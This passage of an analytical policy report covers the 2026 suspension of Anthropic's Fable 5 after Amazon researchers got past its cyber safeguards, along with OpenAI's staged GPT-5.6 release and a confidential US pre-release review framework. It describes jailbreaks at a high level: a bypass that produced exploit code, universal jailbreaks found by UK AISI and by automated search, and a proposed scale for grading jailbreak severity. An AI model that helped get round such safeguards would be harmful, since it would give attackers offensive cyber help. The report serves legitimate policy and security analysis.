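- (iv) The capability gain was therefore small, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

Fable 5's refusal of the first request seems odd if the behaviour was so ordinary. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. It calls these blocked requests a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can get requests in this margin answered without producing the behaviour the classifier is meant to prevent, and Anthropic thinks this is all Amazon's researchers did.

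Anthropic's later account of its safeguards supports only part of this. In July, the company sorted cybersecurity tasks into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It classed fixing simple flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it classed exploit development as high-risk, and it expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company can better check who is asking. By that classification, the safeguards partly failed, because they should have stopped the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had nonetheless described the whole finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The classification doesn't undermine step (iii), since an exploit that eight other models can write gives an attacker little.

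A more serious limit of the comparison is that an exploit eight models can write is too easy to separate a strong model from a weak one. The comparison therefore doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done if a user had applied the same technique to a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether anyone had tried it on harder targets.

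Anthropic did not publish the figures behind its comparison either. Its announcement omits the number of vulnerabilities, the number of attempts for each model, the success rates, the prompts and Amazon's report. Readers can't tell whether Kimi K2.7 found every flaw on the first attempt or needed fifty attempts for some. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the prompts, which other people might have reused, but publishing the counts would not have helped anyone carry out an attack.

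### The case for acting on a narrow finding

In response to the comparison with weaker models, one official told Axios that the government did not see the same risk in other models because none exceeded the capability that Mythos had reached, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. A gap in GPT-5.5's safeguards exposes only what GPT-5.5 can do, but a gap in Fable 5's might expose the model it shares with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself calls better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The official was therefore worried about what the bypass might produce beyond the results Anthropic was measuring.

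On 12 June, three days after the launch, nobody outside the company could rule out that the jailbreak technique extended to harder tasks. If it did, attackers could have used it to break into a hospital or a bank while officials waited for a complete study. Officials could not undo that harm, whereas they could lift a suspension later.

A narrow jailbreak may also be a sign of other weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which reports that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this jailbreak as universal, but it shows how quickly a skilled team can extend a narrow one. AI Village, a group that has run public exercises in attacking AI models, opposed the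 order in *On Fable and Export Controls* but shared part of the concern behind it, accepting that determined attackers can get past such safeguards and that the safeguards give limited long-term protection.

Officials also had reason to discount Anthropic's evidence. The company chose the models, ran the comparison, wrote the summary and picked the outside reader. At the time, its best public product was off the market and it had a stock market listing ahead. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had less obvious reason to exaggerate.

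This case was strongest in the first few days. Fable 5 then stayed offline for another two weeks, long enough for government testers to try the technique on harder tasks, but officials have published no result. S&P Global quoted Kessler assuring Congress that the government "makes its own independent assessments," but the quoted statement does not include what the assessors found.

Some officials made a much stronger claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If true, this would make Anthropic's comparison with Haiku and Kimi irrelevant. But no public evidence supports the claim, and Moussouris described nothing like it in Amazon's report. The figure of five may come from the five or more other companies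 that called officials that week, which may not have jailbroken anything themselves.

### What outside experts disputed

By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi among the models that could reproduce the reported results. But Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the number of signatures is better evidence that security leaders opposed the order than that they had independently reached the same view of the bypass.

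Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the AI security start-up Corridor, organised the letter. He gave his reasons to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He said Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual pieces of proof-of-concept code. Mythos is distinctive because it can search a huge program such as the Linux kernel for hours and then write full exploit chains, in which several exploits work together. Amazon did not claim to have achieved that. He added that, without any bypass, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would do what Amazon had asked of Fable 5, so officials had punished Anthropic over a protection that other models lacked.

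The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also asked why GPT-5.5 had not faced a similar control if the same technique worked on it. The official's remark about Mythos answers this objection only if the technique could give users access to abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks, and nobody has shown publicly that it could.

Stamos also thought Anthropic was partly to blame because it had promoted Mythos as spectacularly beyond all other models, though he agreed it was probably the best at finding bugs. His criticism has some merit, since Anthropic was asking officials to believe both that Mythos was uniquely dangerous and that a gap in the safeguards around the same model was minor. Both claims can be true, but the first makes it reasonable to demand better evidence for the second.

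He also complained that there was no written standard. When US regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, he said, the company knows why and what it must do to fly again, whereas Anthropic did not know what would satisfy the administration. He proposed written rules that would apply only when a model can produce full, usable exploit chains, because finding bugs has become easy. Under those rules, Amazon's finding, as he described it, would not have justified an order.

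Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. She argued that the researchers had made a defensive request and received a defensive answer, and that no developer could block such answers without making the model worse at repairs. But attackers can also ask for repairs, and Anthropic noted in July that people can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch. Her better argument is that attackers can use other models, including open-weight ones that US export controls can't reach.

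Few independent experts publicly defended the order, and those who did focused more on the government's powers than on its evidence. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This argument helps the government if officials had good reason to think the bypass gave foreigners dangerous capabilities. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

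### The retrained classifier

Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 even though it considered the finding minor. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99 percent figure covers one technique, and the company that built the defence also measured the figure. It may not hold for other techniques, and a rate per attempt can understate what a persistent user could achieve. If, for illustration, 1 percent of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's monitoring might catch such a user first. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

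Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement, so the only source for this finding is Anthropic, which benefits from it. If accurate, the finding would cover the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department issued its order. That would be awkward for the department, because Kessler had pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who assessed the risk. The finding and the order are compatible if CAISI judged the safeguards strong overall but weak at this one point, or if it reached its view only after the order. CAISI could settle this by publishing its results with dates.

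A month after the controls ended, the security non-profit FAR.AI published independent test results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It reported running 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and finding no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards resist broad attacks better than some competitors' do. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the retraining and looked for universal jailbreaks, so its results can't show how easily someone could have found a narrow one in June.

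The repair also had a price in false alarms. Anthropic has not published the size of the increase, so the following rates are invented. Suppose the old classifier stopped 2 percent of harmless requests and the new one stops 2.5 percent:

| | False-alarm rate | Harmless requests stopped per million |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| New classifier | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| Increase | 0.5 percentage points | 5,000 |

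A programmer who sends 200 requests a day would be interrupted about one extra time a day. If about a million such requests were mixed with 100 attempts at Amazon's technique, all of which the old classifier would have missed, the new one would stop about 99 of the attempts and raise roughly 50 extra false alarms for each one stopped. That might be worthwhile if each attempt could lead to a serious attack, but blocking them prevents very little if the attacker can simply switch to Kimi K2.7.

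Moussouris had correctly predicted this burden and who would bear it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that it would fall hardest on organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expected every US developer to feel pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid becoming the next target of export controls. Her claim that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour was wrong, however, at least if Anthropic's 99 percent figure is right.

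In mid-June Stamos said he would advise officials to treat a small change to the classifier as a victory and lift the controls. The outcome was close to what he proposed. The controls ended only after Anthropic had blocked behaviour it regarded as low-risk, and no official has publicly accepted the company's comparison with weaker models. Blocking the behaviour therefore probably did more to bring Fable 5 back than Anthropic's rebuttal did.

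### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic's argument may have more influence on later disputes. On 30 June the company pointed out that developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. It proposed four criteria. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding scores very differently from one to the next:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding | Likely score |
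|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Zero or close to it |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks or targets the technique works on | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Simple wording, then several manual steps | Low to middling |
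| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Press reports described it within days of the order | High |

The fuller draft that Anthropic published in July combines the scores into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, the finding gets the lowest level and the other three scores are skipped. Under that rule Amazon's finding would probably rate 0, even though the technique was simple and widely known. Reviewers can raise a provisional level, for instance where several weaknesses combine, but they can't lower it.

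Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating could therefore fall because competitors' models had improved, even if the developer had repaired nothing.

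The criteria are convenient for Anthropic, which was writing them while defending itself over an incident that counts as trivial under them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor, though it admitted to very limited knowledge of the specifics, and remarked that the company was bidding to write rules for the whole industry. But the main idea does not depend on Anthropic's interests, since CNAS independently proposed a scale on which a jailbreak rates lower if it yields only what is already available. CNAS also included a criterion that Anthropic's list lacks, which is whether the jailbreak still works in long conversations and in tasks that the model performs on its own. UK AISI's extended jailbreak would rate higher on that criterion than its first version.

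CNAS also wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it against other companies' models and grade it. This would deal with the conflict of interest, but it takes time that officials believed they didn't have in June. Anthropic's proposal has the same weakness. The company promised to start countering the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but the dispute in June was about what to do before severity had been confirmed. A rule for that period would have to specify how long officials may restrict a model during testing and what happens if the tests find little.

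The latest version is the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the publication could not confirm that the company helped write it. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on four criteria that closely match the draft's, and it also gives capability gain the most weight. A 3 for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, which is what officials feared in Fable 5. The Forum says that a jailbreak scored zero is not necessarily harmless, but that a company can handle it through its ordinary security procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before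 then.

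## OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating the return of Fable 5, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which it had not yet launched. OpenAI agreed, and released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. It accepted government testing but publicly objected to officials having a say over its customers.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is the mid-priced version, and Luna is the cheapest. The limits covered all three, although OpenAI described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

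### How the request came about

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials and working with government agencies for about a month, including while Altman was in Washington in early June, according to Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, which summarises a report by The Information. A source told Axios that this work began before Anthropic took its models offline on 12 June, so the order against Anthropic can't have prompted the talks, though it may well have led OpenAI to agree to the limits.

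Two White House offices made the request, the national cyber director's and the one responsible for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

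In a memo to staff that same Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", The Information reported.

Axios' source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they were getting stricter in general. A source told CNN, in a story carried by Hiru News, that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's published results were more modest. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, on one test of writing exploits. Sol also found bugs and parts of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol's cyber capability "High" rather than "Critical", the top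 level in the company's own risk policy. The blogger thezvi judged the model "still short of Mythos" in *GPT-5.6*.

### What OpenAI accepted and what it rejected

In its launch post, OpenAI said it had previewed the models and its plans to the government and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

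Altman wrote on X that a required preview period for extended red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, "is not a bad idea", according to SmarterX. He added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." TechCentral also quoted the post, citing Reuters.

Testing delays a launch for every customer, while selecting customers gives some companies a head start on others. Officials with that power could reward firms they like or discourage companies from criticising them. OpenAI would also have less control over its sales. But someone has to choose the partners in any limited release, and OpenAI does so itself in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives verified security workers fuller use of its models. Altman was objecting to officials making that choice. They had some reason to want a say, because Anthropic had recently given Mythos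 to a foreign company that US officials distrusted.

Outsiders can't tell whether government officials chose the partners or only checked OpenAI's list, because OpenAI did not name the partners or say whether officials had turned anyone down. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. It told reporters that it supplied names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In his memo, Altman called the same process approval.

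Executive Order 14409 provides for a developer and the government to choose early partners together, so Quartz (2026) was only partly right to argue that this list went beyond the order's voluntary system. But officials had not yet built that system, as OpenAI's executives pointed out in a press briefing on launch day, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a news story reposted by the University of Georgia. The arrangement OpenAI followed had no published criteria for passing and no deadline.

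OpenAI also gave two different reasons for releasing the model in stages. In the launch post, it cited both the government's request and its own uncertainty about how people might use Sol or combine it with other tools. On X, Altman wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". If so, the company had considered its safeguards good enough for the public and did not limit the release because of its own caution.

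### Testing and the public release

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). That night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday. It immediately began widening the preview worldwide (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*).

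A White House official rejected the term "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. This is correct about what Executive Order 14409 requires, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for approval or with Altman's memo. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but what had happened to Fable 5 gave it good reason to expect a binding order if it did.

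Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, noted that Altman gave no details. The system cards, the safety reports OpenAI published with each release, offer some clues. In the summary of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, OpenAI said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The summary of the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier, did not include that claim.

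OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards in between, or it may just have measured them later. It attributed the stricter setting to its own practice of starting conservatively and adjusting after launch. It admitted that the safeguards could interfere with harmless work, and it let users retry blocked prompts on a weaker model.

Even if OpenAI did tighten the safeguards in those two weeks, US officials were not the only people looking for faults:

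- (i) Four private companies had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch.
- (ii) OpenAI's own automated search had produced a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. After repairs, that attack succeeded on none.
- (iii) UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it reported, but UK AISI expected to find more like them.

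OpenAI had given UK AISI's testers information that ordinary attackers lack, including the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, so an outsider would find it harder to do the same than the testers' speed suggests. But any of these findings could have prompted Altman's "many changes". A dated list of the changes, with the tester who prompted each one, would show which of them resulted from the US request.

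### Who criticised the arrangement

Most of the criticism was directed at the government. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, said the administration was "deciding company by company" who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she added, in an Associated Press report that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, argued in Fortune that the country had had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime".

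SmarterX quoted a commentator, Roetzer, who predicted that US companies and agencies would get new models first, and that the public and foreign customers would get them later or never. The first part of the prediction fits GPT-5.6, whose initial partners were US-based according to *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. But the public and foreign customers waited less than two weeks for the model.

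None of these critics blamed OpenAI for agreeing, though there is a case for doing so. By accepting customer selection without a written rule, the company helped establish a practice it said should not last, and made it harder for a smaller developer to refuse. Altman came close to acknowledging this when he told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He argued that a short limited release would get the model to the public soonest. OpenAI met the timetable he had given staff, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

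### Comparing the delay with the suspension of Fable 5

| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Official act | Request before launch | Binding order three days after launch |
| Time without public access | 13 days | About 18 days |
| Access in the meantime | About 20 partners at first | None |
| Customers who lost a working product | None | All Fable 5 users |
| Developer's public objection | To the process becoming permanent and to officials picking customers | To the evidence, the standard and the procedure |
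| Known changes to safeguards | "Many", unspecified | A new classifier |

The 13-day delay runs from the limited release to the public one. This assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, as Altman's post on X implies. If the talks had already pushed back the launch, the delay was longer. But Roytburg and Nolan also reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before general release, so it got some use out of the wait.

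There is no published count of the people affected by either delay. More people may have been waiting for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI intended it for ChatGPT as well as software developers. But they lost nothing they were already using, so the disruption per customer was much greater for Anthropic.

Anthropic had a worse June than OpenAI, but its best public model, Fable 5, was back on sale on 1 July, eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, the government also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations.

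Neither company seems to have lost its technical lead. After GPT-5.6 came out, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in a post, quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, that Sol and Fable had both "opened a large gap with the next-best AIs". His post is little evidence about lost sales, and there are no public figures on those in either case.

### Did cooperation produce the better result?

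OpenAI avoided a legal order, a shutdown and a public quarrel. Its manner may have helped, but so may several other differences.

Timing probably mattered most, since OpenAI had no paying customers to cut off from the new model. Its early consultation with the government was not unusual, as Anthropic had done the same. Anthropic might have agreed to a limited release of Fable 5 if officials had asked before the launch, because it had already chosen one for Mythos Preview.

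Differences between the models may also help explain why GPT-5.6 could launch even though UK AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, when a narrow bypass had been enough to suspend Fable 5. If Sol was somewhat weaker than the model behind Fable 5, officials had less to fear from a failed safeguard. OpenAI had also repaired the known jailbreaks before the public launch. But officials may have come to accept during June that no developer could offer perfect safeguards, in which case OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's earlier argument with them.

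OpenAI also had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk, and the company was suing over it, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. Quartz reported that Altman had confirmed continuing talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI, although Smillie wrote that Altman disputed details of earlier reports that the company had offered 5 percent. Nothing public connects those talks with the release of GPT-5.6.

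Officials also seem to have been relaxed about another OpenAI product that month. On 22 June the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that scored 85.6 percent on a benchmark called CyberGym. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Mythos but met much less political resistance. OpenAI aimed the announcement at security companies and researchers, which may have reassured officials. If it didn't, the muted response suggests that officials trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, even before OpenAI agreed to any limits on GPT-5.6.

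Finally, OpenAI knew from the Fable 5 order how far the government would go, whereas Anthropic had to guess. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made OpenAI's cooperation more likely, and the two cases are not independent tests of two strategies.

Officials also spent a similar amount of time with each company. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks before lifting the controls, and OpenAI waited 13 days for its public launch. Perhaps testing and repairs took about two weeks regardless of how politely the developer dealt with the government. The similarity could also be a coincidence, particularly because agencies had seen GPT-5.6 well before those 13 days began.

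Cooperation most plausibly spared OpenAI the legal consequences. Anthropic got Fable 5 back with a list of commitments and a written threat of new controls if it broke them, while OpenAI has disclosed no comparable terms. But OpenAI did not get a public promise that officials would stop choosing customers. Altman said on 9 July that testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that the government seemed to share those goals. He expected the review of OpenAI's next model to go more smoothly.

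## The confidential US review and the UK AI Security Institute

By the time OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship after GPT-5.6, officials had replaced the improvised talks of June with a written framework for reviewing models before release. The White House has not published that framework. Participating companies know far more about the rules than outsiders do, but even they may not know what standard their models must meet.

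### What outsiders know about the framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was "complete by the deadline" at the start of August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Several technology companies reviewed the text in Washington on 4 August, and Forlini (2026), who described it as still a draft, reported that the administration had no plans to release it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials later listed a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, in a lawsuit over the records. This document is probably the final version.

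According to Axios' sources, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Open models are exempt. The sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art", which lets officials decide case by case. A developer could argue that a cheaper version such as GPT-5.6 Terra falls outside the review, but would have no precise definition to cite.

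Before ruling on a model, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, CISA and the president's science adviser, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. *New AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, contrasts the classified test with earlier federal rules, which relied on the computing power used to train a model. A developer could calculate that figure itself but can't work out its model's result on a secret capability test.

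| What a challenger would want to know | What is public | What a participating developer probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the review covers | A loose description from unnamed sources | The framework's wording |
| The test and the threshold | That they are classified and concern cyber capabilities | Whatever officials choose to share |
| Who decides | The NSA director, after consultation | The same, plus its own contacts |
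| How rival models did | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| How to appeal | No known route | Whether the framework provides one |

Not knowing how rivals did in their reviews may hurt a developer most. A company under review can still compare its model with others, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, but it can't find out whether officials cleared a competitor with similar results. It also can't show that a test was flawed without knowing what the test was. Axios also reported that the framework was supposed to set nondisclosure requirements. These may be meant only to stop officials from leaking a developer's secrets, but if they also bind the developer, it could not take its complaint to the press.

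The framework may include a way for developers to request a second review, though it is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. Courts are unlikely to help while officials are only making requests. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no statute behind it. Such a ruling would protect a developer that officials tried to compel under the framework, but not one that complied because it feared the consequences. Mondaq lists these as national security scrutiny and damage to the company's reputation.

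### The review of GPT-6 Astra

Altman disclosed in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive", CBS News reported. He added that working closely with the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and other countries would matter more as models improved. He did not say whether Astra had counted as a covered model, how long officials took, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

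"Productive" could describe a review that led to useful repairs, one that changed nothing, or a compromise that OpenAI disliked. Altman also had good reason to be polite about officials who would be reviewing his next model. He had asked in July for clarity, fairness and speed. Outsiders could check only the speed, and only if they knew when OpenAI handed Astra over.

Officials seem to have cleared Astra, or at least not to have stopped it. If they had instead judged it too dangerous to give to OpenAI's chosen partners, the company would have had four main options:

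- (i) ask for the reasons, which officials need share only "as appropriate";
- (ii) offer stronger safeguards or fewer partners, then ask for another test;
- (iii) object in public, and so tell customers and rivals that the government considered the model dangerous;
- (iv) release Astra anyway, which the framework allows but which might bring a binding order like the one against Fable 5.

Asking for another test has the best record, since Anthropic got Fable 5 back after CAISI tested a new safeguard. But a developer that does this addresses the officials' concern instead of disputing it. A wrong finding could therefore stand because correcting it would take more effort than satisfying the officials. For the same reason, the fact that OpenAI didn't complain about Astra is weak evidence that it agreed with all the officials' conclusions.

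### Arguments for and against secrecy

The security case for secrecy rests on the review's purpose. A Semafor column argues that its real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities that any state would want to keep private. If there were a public threshold, attackers would also learn which abilities worry officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. Some secrecy also benefits the companies. Jenner & Block considers the confidentiality protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, for instance through public records requests.

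These are good reasons to hide test questions and scores, but weaker reasons to hide who decides, how long a review may take and whether a developer can reply. An exam board keeps its questions secret until the exam but publishes its rules on appeals. The Semafor column concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, though it also says the science of testing AI is too young for there to be much worth hiding yet.

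The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework. Its objection is mainly about law. Tim Harper of the group told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects to the discretion that secrecy protects, arguing that officials can now choose which companies release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the records.

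TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* describes two practical dangers. Officials could speed up reviews for companies the White House likes, and after an accident, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had used outdated tests, skipped a check or never finished. There is no public evidence that any review involved favouritism, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect.

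The three developers that commented on the draft may be content with confidential rules they helped shape, but a smaller company has to decide whether to submit a model under terms it hasn't seen.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the system. The Act gives the public a right to federal records, subject to exemptions. Protect Democracy (2026) said in a sworn declaration that the Office of the National Cyber Director replied without agreeing to speed up the request or giving a date for producing any records. The group appealed on 18 August.

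On 1 September Protect Democracy sued that office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the executive branch of deciding in secret "which models may be released, when, and to whom". The group asked the court to order the release of all unclassified material by 30 September.

The science office answered within two weeks with 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little beyond the involvement of two officials, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* refers to an agreement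 that month between the two sides. On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four defendants, withheld every one of the 30 records it had found:

| Records withheld | Pages | Dates | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
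| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, commercial confidentiality |

Officials said they withheld the 28 messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office. It seems, then, that developers proposed names and officials cleared them. That would reconcile OpenAI's statement that it supplied names for GPT-5.6 with Altman's description of the same process as customer-by-customer approval. The list of messages doesn't show whether officials ever rejected a customer, and it doesn't identify the models, so it's unclear which messages concerned Astra.

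Officials cited the draft order as their record on legal authority, but it dates from nine days before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. If they have no later legal analysis, they are probably relying on the signed order, which does not let them compel anyone. Knowing this would help a developer that wanted to refuse a request.

Officials also changed how they justified withholding the framework. In September, TecnoAndroid reported that the framework was not classified, and that a White House spokesperson had replied that unclassified material did not have to be shared with everyone. In October, officials relied partly on the exemption for classified information. They may have classified the document between those dates, or some passages may have been classified all along. A judge can read the document privately to decide whether the exemption applies.

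Bot Mutiny, a small blog that read the government's letter and list, found no court ruling by 6 November, and none had come to light by early December. If Protect Democracy wins, the framework will probably be released with sensitive passages removed. Companies could then read the terms before handing over a model, though they would not gain a right of appeal.

### Whether CAISSI could give an independent second opinion

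A developer that thinks officials have misjudged its model could ask CAISSI to examine it again. The centre's staff know the leading companies, and Anthropic cited their opinion when Fable 5 returned. But their review would be less useful if they report to the official who made the original judgment.

Since the spring, the White House has become more involved in running the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to CNA's summary of a report from The Information. In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre has since published on at least one Chinese model, but apparently not on an American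 model under review. In October, a White House official told The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* relied on two anonymous former officials for its 8 November account of a request that staff report informally to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but one of its officials had described a similar plan a month earlier. The change in reporting lines is therefore fairly well supported, though nobody has shown that it altered a technical finding.

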